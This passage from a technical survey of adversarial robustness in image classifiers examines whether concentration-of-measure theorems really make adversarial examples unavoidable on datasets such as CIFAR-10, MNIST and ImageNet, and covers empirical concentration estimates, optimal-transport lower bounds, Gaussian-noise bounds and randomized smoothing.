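| Seeds, all classes together | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food, class average | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food, all classes together | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| Synthetic, class average | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| Synthetic, all classes together | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

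All the classes in a data set share most of this localisation. At 96 by 96 pixels, λ is already 2.31 for all the seed pictures together. The small volumes therefore mainly reflect what the pictures share, such as smooth surfaces, and are only weak evidence that the classes are far apart.

If a class lies entirely inside its box, its density must be at least exp(λn) somewhere. Write γ for the mean squared error ε²/n. The guarantee of the cube theorem is then at most

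1 − exp(−n(πγ − λ))/(2π√(nγ)).

When n = 27,648 and γ = 10⁻⁴, ε = 1.66. This γ is at the upper end of the range that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider typical for attacks. For a class spread evenly over the cube, λ = 0, and the formula guarantees that at least 99.998% of inputs are misclassified or have an adversarial example. For λ = 2.91, the exponent changes from −8.7 to about +80,447, and the lower bound becomes about −10³⁴⁹³⁷, which guarantees nothing because probabilities are never negative.

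A larger ε does not make the theorem useful here, because the guarantee can be positive only if ε is about 160 or more, and an entirely black picture and an entirely white one are only 166 apart. Even at 32 by 32 pixels, with λ = 0.80, ε has to be about 28, half the distance between black and white at that size.

### How reliable are these volumes?

A box has zero volume unless there are more pictures than dimensions. At 96 by 96 pixels, the pictures have 27,648 dimensions, but there were only 300 photographs of each kind of seed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made 100 altered copies of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. Three hundred photographs can differ from one another in at most 299 independent directions, so the variation in the other 27,349 comes from the alterations. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the copies as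 a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class.

Even 30,000 independent photographs would have been a small sample for 27,648 dimensions. In a Gaussian sample, the directions with the least variation look narrower than they are. According to random-matrix theory, this error would raise λ by about 0.03 at 32 by 32 pixels and by about 0.4 at 96 by 96. A new picture would also probably fall outside the box, because on average it would set a new maximum or minimum in about two of the 27,648 directions. The box therefore may not meet the definition of localisation, which requires it to contain most of the class.

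The steep rise of λ with resolution is also a reason for caution. *Normalization-equivariant Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the spectra of images follow power laws related to self-similarity, which means that fine detail has much the same statistics as coarse structure. A 96-by-96 picture consists of nine 32-by-32 patches. If each patch varied as much as a small picture does, only the dependence between patches would raise λ, so λ would be only slightly higher for the large picture. The measured rise is much larger. These pictures may be unusually smooth at fine scales, or filtering and compression may have removed detail from the copies.

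Another error could instead make the estimate of λ too low, because the pictures may fill only a small part of the box. The conclusion about the cube theorem doesn't depend on an accurate λ, because at γ = 10⁻⁴ the guarantee is useful only if λ is below roughly πγ, or 0.0003, and the measured value is about 9,000 times as large.

### Estimates of density

A different method avoids both the boxes and the altered copies. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network on 64-by-64-pixel versions of ImageNet photographs to estimate the probability of any picture. Two networks trained on separate parts of the data gave nearly identical estimates. On new photographs, the model encodes each colour value in an average of 3.36 bits, compared with the 8 a computer normally uses.

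At least half of the photographs must need no more than twice this average, or 6.72 bits per value. At most 2^(6.72n) of the 2^(8n) possible pictures can have codes that short. So at least half of all photographs belong to a set that makes up no more than 2^(−1.28n) of the cube, which is a localisation rate of 0.89. If nearly all photographs needed close to the average number of bits, the rate would be 3.2. Both rates are far above what the cube theorem allows.

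Photographs differ a great deal in probability density. *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (Krusinga, Shah and colleagues, 2019) estimated this density using generative adversarial networks. In these, a generator turns a latent vector, here 100 random numbers, into a picture, and is trained to make pictures that a second network misclassifies as real. The density at a generated picture is the density of its latent vector divided by the factor by which the generator stretches volume there. Another network then learned to predict this density from the picture alone.

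The MNIST digits with the highest density were all 1s, even when the training data contained no 1s. A model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave MNIST digits a higher density than most of the photographs. Krusinga and colleagues concluded that simple, smooth pictures lie in a region of extremely high density that is too small to hold much probability. The vast majority of CIFAR-10 photographs lie outside that region.

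Such a peak could make the cube theorem look weaker than it is, because U is the highest density anywhere in a class. Discarding a few very plain pictures and applying the theorem to the rest would not be enough for ImageNet photographs, because the coding argument shows that at least half of them lie in the small set. The densities that Krusinga and colleagues estimated can't be used in the theorem directly, because they describe a 100-dimensional surface inside the cube, and a distribution on such a surface has infinite density in the cube.

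*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* proposes avoiding infinite densities by adding a little random noise to every colour value before attacking. The density is then finite, but with uniform noise of up to 8/255 in either direction, it can still be as high as 15.9ⁿ, which corresponds to a λ of 2.77. At that density, the theorem would remain vacuous for any attack small enough to be of interest.

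### More pixels without more detail

Shafahi and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the number of pixels. They replaced each pixel of an MNIST digit with a b-by-b block of identical pixels. For b = 2, this raises the dimension from 784 to 3,136 without adding any information to the image.

They proved that the limits on robustness then scale with b. Every classifier of the original digits has an adversarial risk of at least p at distance ε exactly when every classifier of the enlarged digits has a risk of at least p at distance bε. A classifier of enlarged digits can label original ones if they are enlarged first, which multiplies the ℓ2 size of a change by b. A classifier of original digits can label enlarged ones by averaging each block, which divides the size of a change by at least b. Enlarging a picture also multiplies its norm by b, so the largest achievable robustness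 relative to the norm stays the same.

Ordinary networks nevertheless became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. Shafahi and colleagues then used adversarial training, which trains networks on attacked pictures. The attack size needed to fool these networks doubled each time the width of the picture doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifiers. So the extra vulnerability of the ordinary networks came from their training, not from a limit set by the dimension.

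A network for CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions, was far more vulnerable than one for the enlarged digits, with 3,136, whether or not the networks were adversarially trained. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this at least partly to the greater variety of photographs, which gives them a lower U. The comparison can't isolate the effect of variety, because recognising objects in photographs is also harder than reading digits. The cube theorem doesn't give a numerical bound for the enlarged digits either, because images made of blocks of identical pixels have zero volume in the cube, which makes U infinite.

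### Are the classes far apart?

If image classes are well separated, a robust classifier exists regardless of their volume. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. Their data sets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and a subset of ImageNet.

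| Data set | Usual attack size ε | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.005 | 0.180 |

All of these distances are more than 2ε. The last two exclude a few pictures that were very noisy or appeared twice with different labels. Distances from test pictures to training pictures of other classes were slightly larger.

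Yang and colleagues also proved that if every two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class makes no errors under any change smaller than r. Such a change moves the input less than r away from its own class and leaves it more than r from every other class. Building this classifier requires knowing where every possible member of each class lies, but a data set contains only some of them.

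In high dimensions, samples from two classes can be far apart even when the classes overlap completely. Suppose two classes of 32-by-32 pictures are both uniform over the whole cube, so no classifier can do better than guessing. In a sample of 50,000 pictures, the closest two with different labels would still be about 0.9 apart in ℓ∞ distance, farther than in any of the real data sets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for the full distribution, but they argue that any close pairs must be rare because none turned up in the test sets.

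Human vision is better evidence that the classes are separated. Pal and colleagues point out that a small ℓ2 change to a picture of a dog is unlikely to turn it into a picture of a cat. If people label nearly all photographs confidently and keep the same label under every change of size ε, the classes must be at least nearly separated at that scale. This argument doesn't require estimating volume or density, but it covers only changes that don't alter people's answers.

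Even when a robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems in which the sign of one coordinate always gives the correct label. A learning algorithm can find this rule and make no errors on ordinary inputs. Each problem also has a perfectly robust classifier, but that classifier must use the other coordinates, whose relation to the label can be any yes-or-no function. A limited number of examples reveals little about such a function.

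Localisation and separation also do not protect a classifier that makes a few mistakes. In the example of the two small clusters, if a classifier mislabels 1% of the dark pictures, nearly all the dark pictures are close to a mislabelled one. For a cluster with sides of 0.054, which gives the same λ of 2.91 as the seeds at 96 by 96 pixels, a change with a mean squared error of at most 6 × 10⁻⁷ is enough to reach a misclassified picture from 99% of the inputs. Localisation defeats the cube theorem, but a class can occupy a tiny part of the cube and still be highly concentrated within it. Localisation therefore does not violate the assumptions behind the impossibility theorems in general, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues treat it as if it does.

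## How concentrated are image data sets when measured?

Small volumes do not show whether photographs are concentrated, so researchers have tried to measure the concentration function h(α, ε) itself. This is difficult because nobody knows the distribution of photographs or can search all possible sets.

### Estimating concentration from a sample

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar and colleagues replaced the distribution with a sample and searched only a family of simple sets. Among the sets in that family that contain at least a share α of the training pictures, they looked for the one whose ε-expansion contains the fewest training pictures. They then counted the test pictures in that set and in its expansion.

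Apart from sampling error, such an estimate can only be too high, because h(α, ε) is the smallest probability that the expansion of a set with probability α can have. An estimate of 6% shows that an adversarial risk of only 6% is possible in principle, since a classifier could be wrong inside the set and right everywhere else. An estimate of 90% doesn't show that a high adversarial risk is unavoidable, because the search may have missed a set with a smaller expansion.

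The sets have to be simple because a complicated set can fit the sample and nothing else. For example, the set of exactly the 5,000 training pictures in one CIFAR-10 class contains 10% of the training pictures. The nearest training picture of another class is at least 0.212 away in ℓ∞ distance, so expanding the set by 8/255 adds no other training pictures. But a new photograph almost never matches an old one exactly, so the set's true probability is practically zero.

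Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that the estimate is reliable if the sample gives nearly the right probability for every set in the family and for every expansion of those sets. If all these errors are at most δ, then

h_G(α − δ, ε) − δ ≤ estimate ≤ h_G(α + δ, ε) + δ,

where h_G is the concentration function with the search limited to the family G. The condition on the expansions is a real restriction, because a simple set can have a complicated expansion. When Mahloujifar and colleagues tried sets defined by neural networks, the results on training pictures did not carry over to test pictures.

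They also proved that the estimate converges to the true h if the sets gradually become more complex and the sample grows fast enough. For unions of T boxes, T⁴ samples are enough. For 40 boxes that is 2.56 million pictures, but CIFAR-10 has 60,000, so the theorem gives little assurance about the actual estimates. The test pictures are better evidence because they were not used in the search. Counting how many fall in the chosen set and in its expansion gives a direct estimate of each probability. With 30,000 test pictures, a share of about 6% has a standard error of only 0.14 percentage points.

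### Half-spaces, boxes and balls

Gilmer and colleagues had already used this approach on MNIST, with half-spaces as the simple sets. They found the direction in which the digits vary most and cut off the 1% of training digits that lay farthest along it. The cut-off region also contained 1% of the test digits, and the average ℓ2 distance from a test digit to the region was 6.59. No theorem that uses only the distribution of the digits and an error rate of 1% could therefore guarantee a smaller average distance. Errors were much closer in an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, at an average distance of 1.3. In an adversarially trained network with an error rate of 1.4%, the average was about 5.0, which is probably an overestimate because attacks can miss the nearest error.

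A half-space's distance from the digits depends strongly on the direction of the cut. A half-space across a direction in which the digits hardly vary contained only 0.01% of them, yet its average distance from a digit was 0.084. On a sphere, the inputs vary equally in every direction, so all half-spaces with the same probability are equally far away.

For the ℓ∞ distance, Mahloujifar and colleagues defined the error region as everything outside a collection of boxes. They ranked the training images by distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, grouped the most crowded ones into clusters and drew a box around each cluster. This keeps errors out of crowded areas, where a single error would be close to many images. They adjusted the number of images in the clusters until the region outside the boxes had the required probability.

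On CIFAR-10, with a required error rate of 5%, the resulting region contained 5.94% of the test images, and expanding it by 8/255 raised that to 18.13%. The expanded region contained only 13.69% of the training images, so the search had overfitted somewhat. Mahloujifar and colleagues also used the test images to choose the number of boxes, which may make the 18.13% slightly too low.

A leading robust network of the time misclassified 12.70% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 52.96% of attacked ones. Mahloujifar and colleagues searched for a region similar in size to the set of ordinary pictures the network misclassified. The region they found contained 14.22% of the test pictures and grew to 29.21%, so concentration could not account for the remaining 24 percentage points. On MNIST, the corresponding network had an error rate of 1.20% and an adversarial risk of 10.70% at ε = 0.3, while the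 best region grew from 1.35% to 8.28%. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that the MNIST network was close to the limit, but a better search later found a region that hardly grew.

For the ℓ2 distance, they built the error region from balls centred on training pictures, adding at each step the ball that increased the expansion least. On MNIST, expanding this region by a distance of 1.58 raised its share of the images from about 1% to 2.19%, compared with 3.92% for a half-space of the kind that Gilmer and colleagues used. On CIFAR-10, the two shapes grew by about the same amount at a distance of 0.49, the balls from 5.14% to 5.83% and the half-space from 5.27% to 5.93%.

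### Why a half-space can expand slowly

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, extended the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to Gaussians with a different spread in each direction. They also extended it to every ℓp distance with p ≥ 2, a family that includes both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. If Σ is the covariance matrix, every set E satisfies

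P(E_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(E)) + ε/‖Σ^(1/2)‖ₚ).

Multiplying a standard Gaussian vector z by the matrix Σ^(1/2) and adding the mean gives an input x. The norm ‖Σ^(1/2)‖ₚ is the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch a vector's ℓp length.

The proof reduces the problem to a standard Gaussian variable z. When p ≥ 2, the ℓp length of a vector is at most its ℓ2 length, so moving z by an ℓ2 distance t moves x by an ℓp distance of at most t · ‖Σ^(1/2)‖ₚ. An attacker who may move x by ε can therefore make any change to z of size up to ε/‖Σ^(1/2)‖ₚ, and the ordinary inequality applies to z.

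For the ℓ2 distance, ‖Σ^(1/2)‖₂ is the standard deviation in the direction of greatest spread, and a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to that direction gives equality. For a standard Gaussian and the ℓ∞ distance, the norm is 1, and a half-space that depends on a single coordinate gives equality. An attacker who can change every coordinate by ε then has no advantage over one who can change only that coordinate by ε.

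Differences in overall brightness can make pictures vary far more in one direction than in any other. Suppose that each of the 3,072 colour values in a small picture is the sum of 0.5, a Gaussian brightness shared by the whole picture (standard deviation 0.2) and independent Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.1). The standard deviation of the pictures is then 0.2 × √3,072, or about 11.1, in the direction in which all colour values rise together, and 0.1 in every perpendicular direction.

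If a classifier is wrong on exactly the brightest 5% of pictures, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 shifts the boundary of the error region by 0.5/11.1, or 0.045 standard deviations, so the adversarial risk is only 5.5%. The inequality implies that no other error region with 5% probability has a lower risk. If the classifier is instead wrong on the 5% of pictures that lie farthest along a perpendicular direction, the same change shifts the boundary by five standard deviations and the risk is 99.96%. If the same total variance were spread evenly over all directions, every classifier with a 5% error rate would have a risk of at least 72%.

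The brightest 5% of images are also hard for an ℓ∞ attacker to reach. Adding 8/255 to every colour value raises an image's average by only 0.031, or 0.16 standard deviations, and increases the risk to 6.8%.

This bound does not change with resolution. Shrinking a picture by averaging neighbouring pixels leaves its average brightness unchanged, and an ℓ∞ change of ε never moves that average by more than ε. The brightest 5% of any collection of photographs therefore give the same upper bound on h at 32 by 32 pixels as at 224 by 224. The same is true for ℓ2 changes with a fixed mean squared error. This partly answers a criticism by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who point out that the published measurements cover only low-resolution data sets and do not show how concentration changes with resolution. The true h could still fall below this bound as resolution rises.

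### The estimates from half-spaces

For a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to a vector w of length 1, the ℓ∞ distance from an input is the Euclidean distance divided by the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. So for the half-space to grow slowly, the pictures must vary a lot along w, and that sum must be small. Prescott and colleagues started with the principal components of the training pictures. They raised the entries of each component to various powers, which changes how much the largest entries dominate, and kept the direction in which the half-space grew least.

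A test of the method used 30,000 samples from a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, where the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the exact answer. A region with 50% probability must grow to at least 84.13% when expanded by an ℓ∞ distance of 1, and the search found a half-space that grew to 84.18%. For a region with 5% probability, the exact answer is 25.95% and the search reached 26.37%. This test favours the method because half-spaces are the sets that grow least under a Gaussian.

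The boxes did very badly on the same samples. For a required probability of 5%, the best region grew to 89.75%, and for 50% the search found no region that expanded to less than 100%. A short calculation explains why. A cube centred on the mean that contains 95% of this Gaussian extends 3.99 in each direction. An input inside it is safe only if all 784 coordinates are more than 1 from the sides, and only 11% of inputs meet this condition. For a cube that contains half of the Gaussian, the safe share is about one in ten million.

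On real pictures, too, the half-spaces grew far less than the regions outside boxes. The table gives the share of test pictures in each region before and after expansion in ℓ∞ distance. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing.

| Data set | ε | Outside boxes (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | Half-space (Prescott and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.23% → 3.64% | 1.22% → 1.35% |
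| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 6.13% → 17.46% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

These numbers confine h to a narrow range. For CIFAR-10, h(5%, 8/255) is at least 5%, because a set's expansion is never smaller than the set, and at most about 6.3%, as the half-space shows. Intrinsic robustness at that error rate is therefore between about 93.7% and 95%. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not an important cause of the vulnerability of existing classifiers on these data sets. This conclusion is well supported as a claim about what the distribution of pictures makes unavoidable.

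### Would a trained classifier make these errors?

The 6.28% comes from a hypothetical classifier that misclassifies nearly every image on one side of a flat boundary and none on the other. Gilmer and colleagues had already acknowledged that their half-space did not match the errors of any trained model. Prescott and colleagues left open whether training could produce such a classifier.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, turned this into an objection to the whole approach. The concentration function depends only on the inputs, even though the difficulty of learning depends on their labels. Their example has two equally common classes, each a Gaussian cluster with the same spread in every direction, and the correct label depends on which side of the midpoint an input lies. They proved that the slowest-growing error region is a half-space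 on the far side of one cluster, as far as possible from the other class. Almost any learning method would classify those inputs correctly and make its errors near the border between the classes instead.

In this example, however, the location of the errors makes only a moderate difference. Suppose the centre of each cluster is three standard deviations from the border. The best error region with 1% probability grows to 7.3% when expanded by one standard deviation and to 24% when expanded by two. A strip of the same probability just beside the border grows to 8.4% and 32%. The direction in which the errors extend can matter much more when the spread is uneven, as in the brightness model. A trained network could make its errors in low-variance directions and have a risk near 100%, even though h is close to the error rate.

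Zhang and Evans responded by searching only for regions that contain pictures a classifier might plausibly get wrong. They used CIFAR-10H, a data set that records how many people chose each label for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. From these answers they calculated a label uncertainty for every picture:

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share for any other label).

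If 90% of people see a cat in a picture, 10% see a dog and the official label is "cat", the picture's label uncertainty is 0.2. It is 1 if another label is as popular as the official one, and 2 if everyone agrees on a different label. More than 80% of the test pictures score below 0.1.

The pictures that trained networks misclassify are more ambiguous than average. For leading robust networks, the misclassified pictures had an average label uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with below 0.1 for all test pictures. Zhang and Evans therefore required the error region to have an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17 and repeated the search, using cubes for ℓ∞ and balls for ℓ2.

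For an ordinary error rate of about 8% and ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, their estimate of intrinsic robustness fell from 90% to 82%. The best robust network at the time had a similar error rate and classified 66% of attacked pictures correctly, so the requirement closed about a third of the gap. At an error rate of 5% the effect was much smaller for this attack, though it increased with the size of the attack:

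| Attack | Intrinsic robustness, any region | Regions with label uncertainty of at least 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| ℓ2, 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

The difference of 1.4 percentage points at 8/255 is barely larger than the standard deviation between repeated runs, which was 1.0 point with the requirement. The search and the test each had only 5,000 pictures, so a region with a probability of 5% contains about 250 test pictures.

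Zhang and Evans describe 82% as the most robustness one can hope for at that error rate, but their method does not establish this. A search through a limited family can miss the region that grows most slowly, and so underestimate intrinsic robustness. The underestimate can be large. In the earlier estimates for CIFAR-10, replacing boxes with half-spaces lowered the adversarial risk from 18.13% to 6.28%. A better search with the same label requirement might also find a region that grows more slowly.

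The requirement also describes networks' errors only loosely, because it applies only to a region's average label uncertainty. A region meets it if one picture in ten has a label uncertainty of 1.2 and the other nine, which are easy for people, have 0.06. Requiring more realistic errors could reduce the estimate further. The 82% is best read as a sign that the limit is sensitive to which errors one allows.

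Zhang and Evans also tested letting a classifier decline to answer. When one robust network skipped the 2% of pictures with label uncertainty above 0.7, its accuracy on attacked pictures rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. The increase could not have exceeded 1.2 points, even if the network had failed on every skipped picture. So very ambiguous pictures are nearly always vulnerable, but there are too few to explain why attacks succeed on 40% of the test set.

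Extending the method to other data sets would require many human answers for each picture. As a substitute, Zhang and Evans tried an existing technique that uses a network's predicted probabilities to detect mislabelled pictures. The pictures it selected overlapped only weakly with those that people found ambiguous.

### Limits for the best possible classifier

A different kind of measurement uses the labels from the start and doesn't assume any error rate. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) calculated the lowest error rate that any classifier could have under attack when two classes are equally common. If two pictures from different classes are at most 2ε apart, an attacker can move both to their midpoint, so the classifier gets at least one of them wrong.

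To turn this into a bound for a data set, one forms as many pairs as possible, each with one picture from each class, at most 2ε apart, using no picture twice. Under attack, the classifier misclassifies at least one picture in each pair. With 2,000 pictures in each class and 400 pairs, that is at least 400 errors on 4,000 pictures, or an error rate of at least 10%.

Some classifier achieves exactly this bound. A theorem of König shows that one can remove 400 pictures so that no two remaining pictures from different classes are within 2ε of each other. A classifier can then give up on the removed pictures and label all the others correctly under every allowed change. Bhagoji and colleagues proved the general version for arbitrary distributions. It replaces the count of pairs with C, the smallest share of probability that must move more than 2ε to turn one class's distribution into the other's.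 The lowest possible error rate under attack is (1 − C)/2.

This limit differs from the one derived from the concentration function. Take the two Gaussian clusters again, with each centre three standard deviations from the border, and let an input's true label be the cluster it came from. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is optimal here, and that the attacker's best strategy is to push each cluster straight towards the other. At ε equal to one standard deviation, the best classifier has an error rate of 2.3% under attack. A classifier that is wrong on 1% of unattacked inputs has an adversarial risk of at least 7.3%, because concentration puts at least that share of inputs within ε of an error. The first limit comes from the closeness of the classes and applies even to a classifier that makes no errors without an attack. The second limit, which comes from the spread within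 the data, doesn't apply to such a classifier.

Bhagoji and colleagues calculated their bound for classes 3 and 7 of three data sets, using 2,000 training pictures from each class. For ℓ∞ changes on MNIST, the bound was zero until ε reached 0.5, at which point an attacker can turn every picture the same grey. On CIFAR-10 it was still zero at 0.2, more than six times the usual attack size of 8/255. The bound was more informative for ℓ2 changes, but robustly trained networks still had error rates above it, especially on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training stopped working on CIFAR-10 once ε exceeded 1.5, although the lowest possible error rate reaches 50% only at a much larger ε.

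With more than two classes, counting pairs is not enough. Suppose three equally likely pictures belong to three different classes. If an attacker can change any two of them into the same picture, but not all three, a classifier that guesses between the two candidates is right half the time. If all three can become the same picture, it is right only a third of the time. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, listed the groups of pictures that can become the same picture and used linear programming to find the lowest possible error rate.

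Larger groups mattered little at commonly used attack sizes. On the full CIFAR-10 training set with an ℓ2 change of 3, Dai and colleagues found 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, but including them did not change the bound. At ℓ2 changes of 1 and 2, the lowest possible error rate was zero, while the best networks with mathematically proven robustness had error rates of 60% and 80%. In a smaller test with planes, birds and ships, an adversarially trained network had an error rate of about 60% at a size where the lowest possible rate was near zero, compared with 67% for guessing among the three classes.

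*An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) presents faster algorithms for the same problem. The algorithms ignore groups above a chosen size. This can only lower the calculated bound, so it remains a valid lower limit on the error rate for the pictures in the sample.

A bound of zero is weak evidence that a robust classifier exists for new photographs. The optimal classifier in these calculations can adapt to every picture in the sample, so on average its error rate is at most the lowest rate possible for the whole distribution. It can be far lower. If two classes of uniformly random pictures overlapped completely, no pairs would form at the usual attack sizes, and the bound would be zero even though no classifier could tell the classes apart. A clearly positive bound would be evidence of a real limit, but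 none has appeared on these data sets at the usual attack sizes. The concentration estimates are less prone to this problem because Mahloujifar, Prescott and their colleagues measured the growth of each region on pictures outside the training sample.

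## Does the Gaussian theorem hold for noise around a single image?

The distribution of photographs is unknown, but adding Gaussian noise to one photograph produces a known distribution. If we add an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ to each of the n colour values of a picture x₀, the noisy copies follow a Gaussian distribution centred on x₀. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality therefore applies to them without any assumption about photographs.

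### A bound for noisy copies

Suppose a classifier mislabels a fraction μ of the noisy copies, where the correct label of a copy is the label of the original picture. Dividing all distances by σ gives a standard Gaussian, so the share of copies within ε of an error is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

For μ below one half, this expression reaches one half at ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is therefore at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with equality when the error region is a half-space. Saving the copies as ordinary pictures requires clipping values outside the range 0 to 1. Clipping never increases the distance between two pictures, so the bound still holds.

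With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the bound is 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23. The noise has a norm of about σ√n, which is 5.54 for a 32-by-32 image (n = 3,072) and 38.8 for a 224-by-224 image (n = 150,528). At least half of the noisy copies are therefore closer to an error than to the original image, by a factor of about 24 at the smaller size and 167 at the larger size.

A classifier must have an extremely low error rate on noisy copies of an image to be robust on them. At σ = 0.6, it could mislabel at most about 4 in 10¹⁷ noisy copies for the median distance from a copy to the nearest error to reach 5. Changes smaller than that are barely visible in ImageNet pictures. When Ford and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet pictures with noise at σ = 0.6, it still mislabelled 40% of noisy test pictures.

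### How close real networks come to the bound

Ford and colleagues compared the bound with results from five networks. Three classified CIFAR-10 pictures: one trained normally, one trained on noisy pictures and one trained adversarially. The other two classified ImageNet photographs, one trained with noise and one without. For each test picture, they made 1,000 noisy copies and ran a 200-step attack on every copy to find the nearest error.

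The median distances were already close to the bound for all five networks. The attack can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be smaller than measured and further from the bound. Even so, a network has little room to become more robust on noisy copies unless it also makes fewer errors on them. Consistent with this, adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest error mainly by reducing the error rate in noise, although it never used random noise.

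Several failed defences fit it too. Ford and colleagues tested published defences for ImageNet, such as compressing a picture or reducing its colour depth before classifying it. Other researchers had already shown that these methods only made errors harder for standard attacks to find. None of the methods improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have shown that they didn't work.

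### From noisy copies to the photograph itself

The theorem does not bound the distance from the original photograph to the nearest error. In high dimensions almost no noisy copy lies near the photograph, so a result about typical copies may not hold for the photograph itself. Suppose a classifier is wrong exactly when the norm of the noise is in the top 1%. With σ = 0.1 and n = 3,072, the nearest error is 5.71 from the photograph, but half of the noisy copies are within about 0.17 of an error.

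By contrast, if the decision boundary is flat and 1% of the copies lie beyond it, its distance from the photograph is exactly −σΦ⁻¹(0.01), the same 0.23 as before. Ford and colleagues tested whether networks resemble this case. For each photograph, they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of copies, then searched for the error nearest to the photograph. Most results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

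The prediction can fail for a single picture. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246 from the original, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, which the network classified as "indri".

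It can also fail for a whole network. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small ℓ∞ changes better than an ordinary network but was less accurate in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 (78% compared with 97%). Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat, since a network can resist small changes to a digit by rounding each pixel to black or white.

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023), Sutton, Zhou and colleagues report results that seem to contradict the link between noise and attacks. They trained small networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, and an attack succeeded on about 90% of test pictures. For each picture where the attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random changes up to five times as large as the attack. At least one of these changes caused an error for only 2.6% of the pictures. For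 a standard ImageNet network, random changes up to ten times as large as the attack caused an error for 2.5% of the pictures where the attack succeeded.

These results are compatible with those of Ford and colleagues. If the boundary is flat, noise must be about 24 times as large as the smallest successful attack to push 1% of noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture across it, and 167 times as large for a 224-by-224 picture. At ten times the attack size, the chance that at least one of 2,000 random changes crosses a flat boundary is about 3 in 100,000 for CIFAR-10. Sutton and colleagues found errors for 41% of vulnerable pictures at that size, far more than a flat boundary would produce. Either the boundaries curve towards the pictures, or the attack missed closer errors.

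The two groups disagree about training on noise. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved robustness to attacks, while Sutton and colleagues found little improvement and a large drop in accuracy. So for clean photographs, the link between noise and adversarial examples is an empirical pattern with known exceptions rather than a theorem.

### Using noise to guarantee robustness

The same formula can also work in a defender's favour. Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which makes many noisy copies of its input, runs f on each and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f gives the top answer on a share p of the copies, with p above one half, then g keeps that answer under every ℓ2 change smaller than

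σΦ⁻¹(p).

Changing the input by δ moves every noisy copy by δ. If f gives an answer other than the top one on a share μ = 1 − p of the original copies, it does so on at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ‖δ‖/σ) of the moved copies. The top answer keeps its majority as long as this bound is below one half, which gives the formula.

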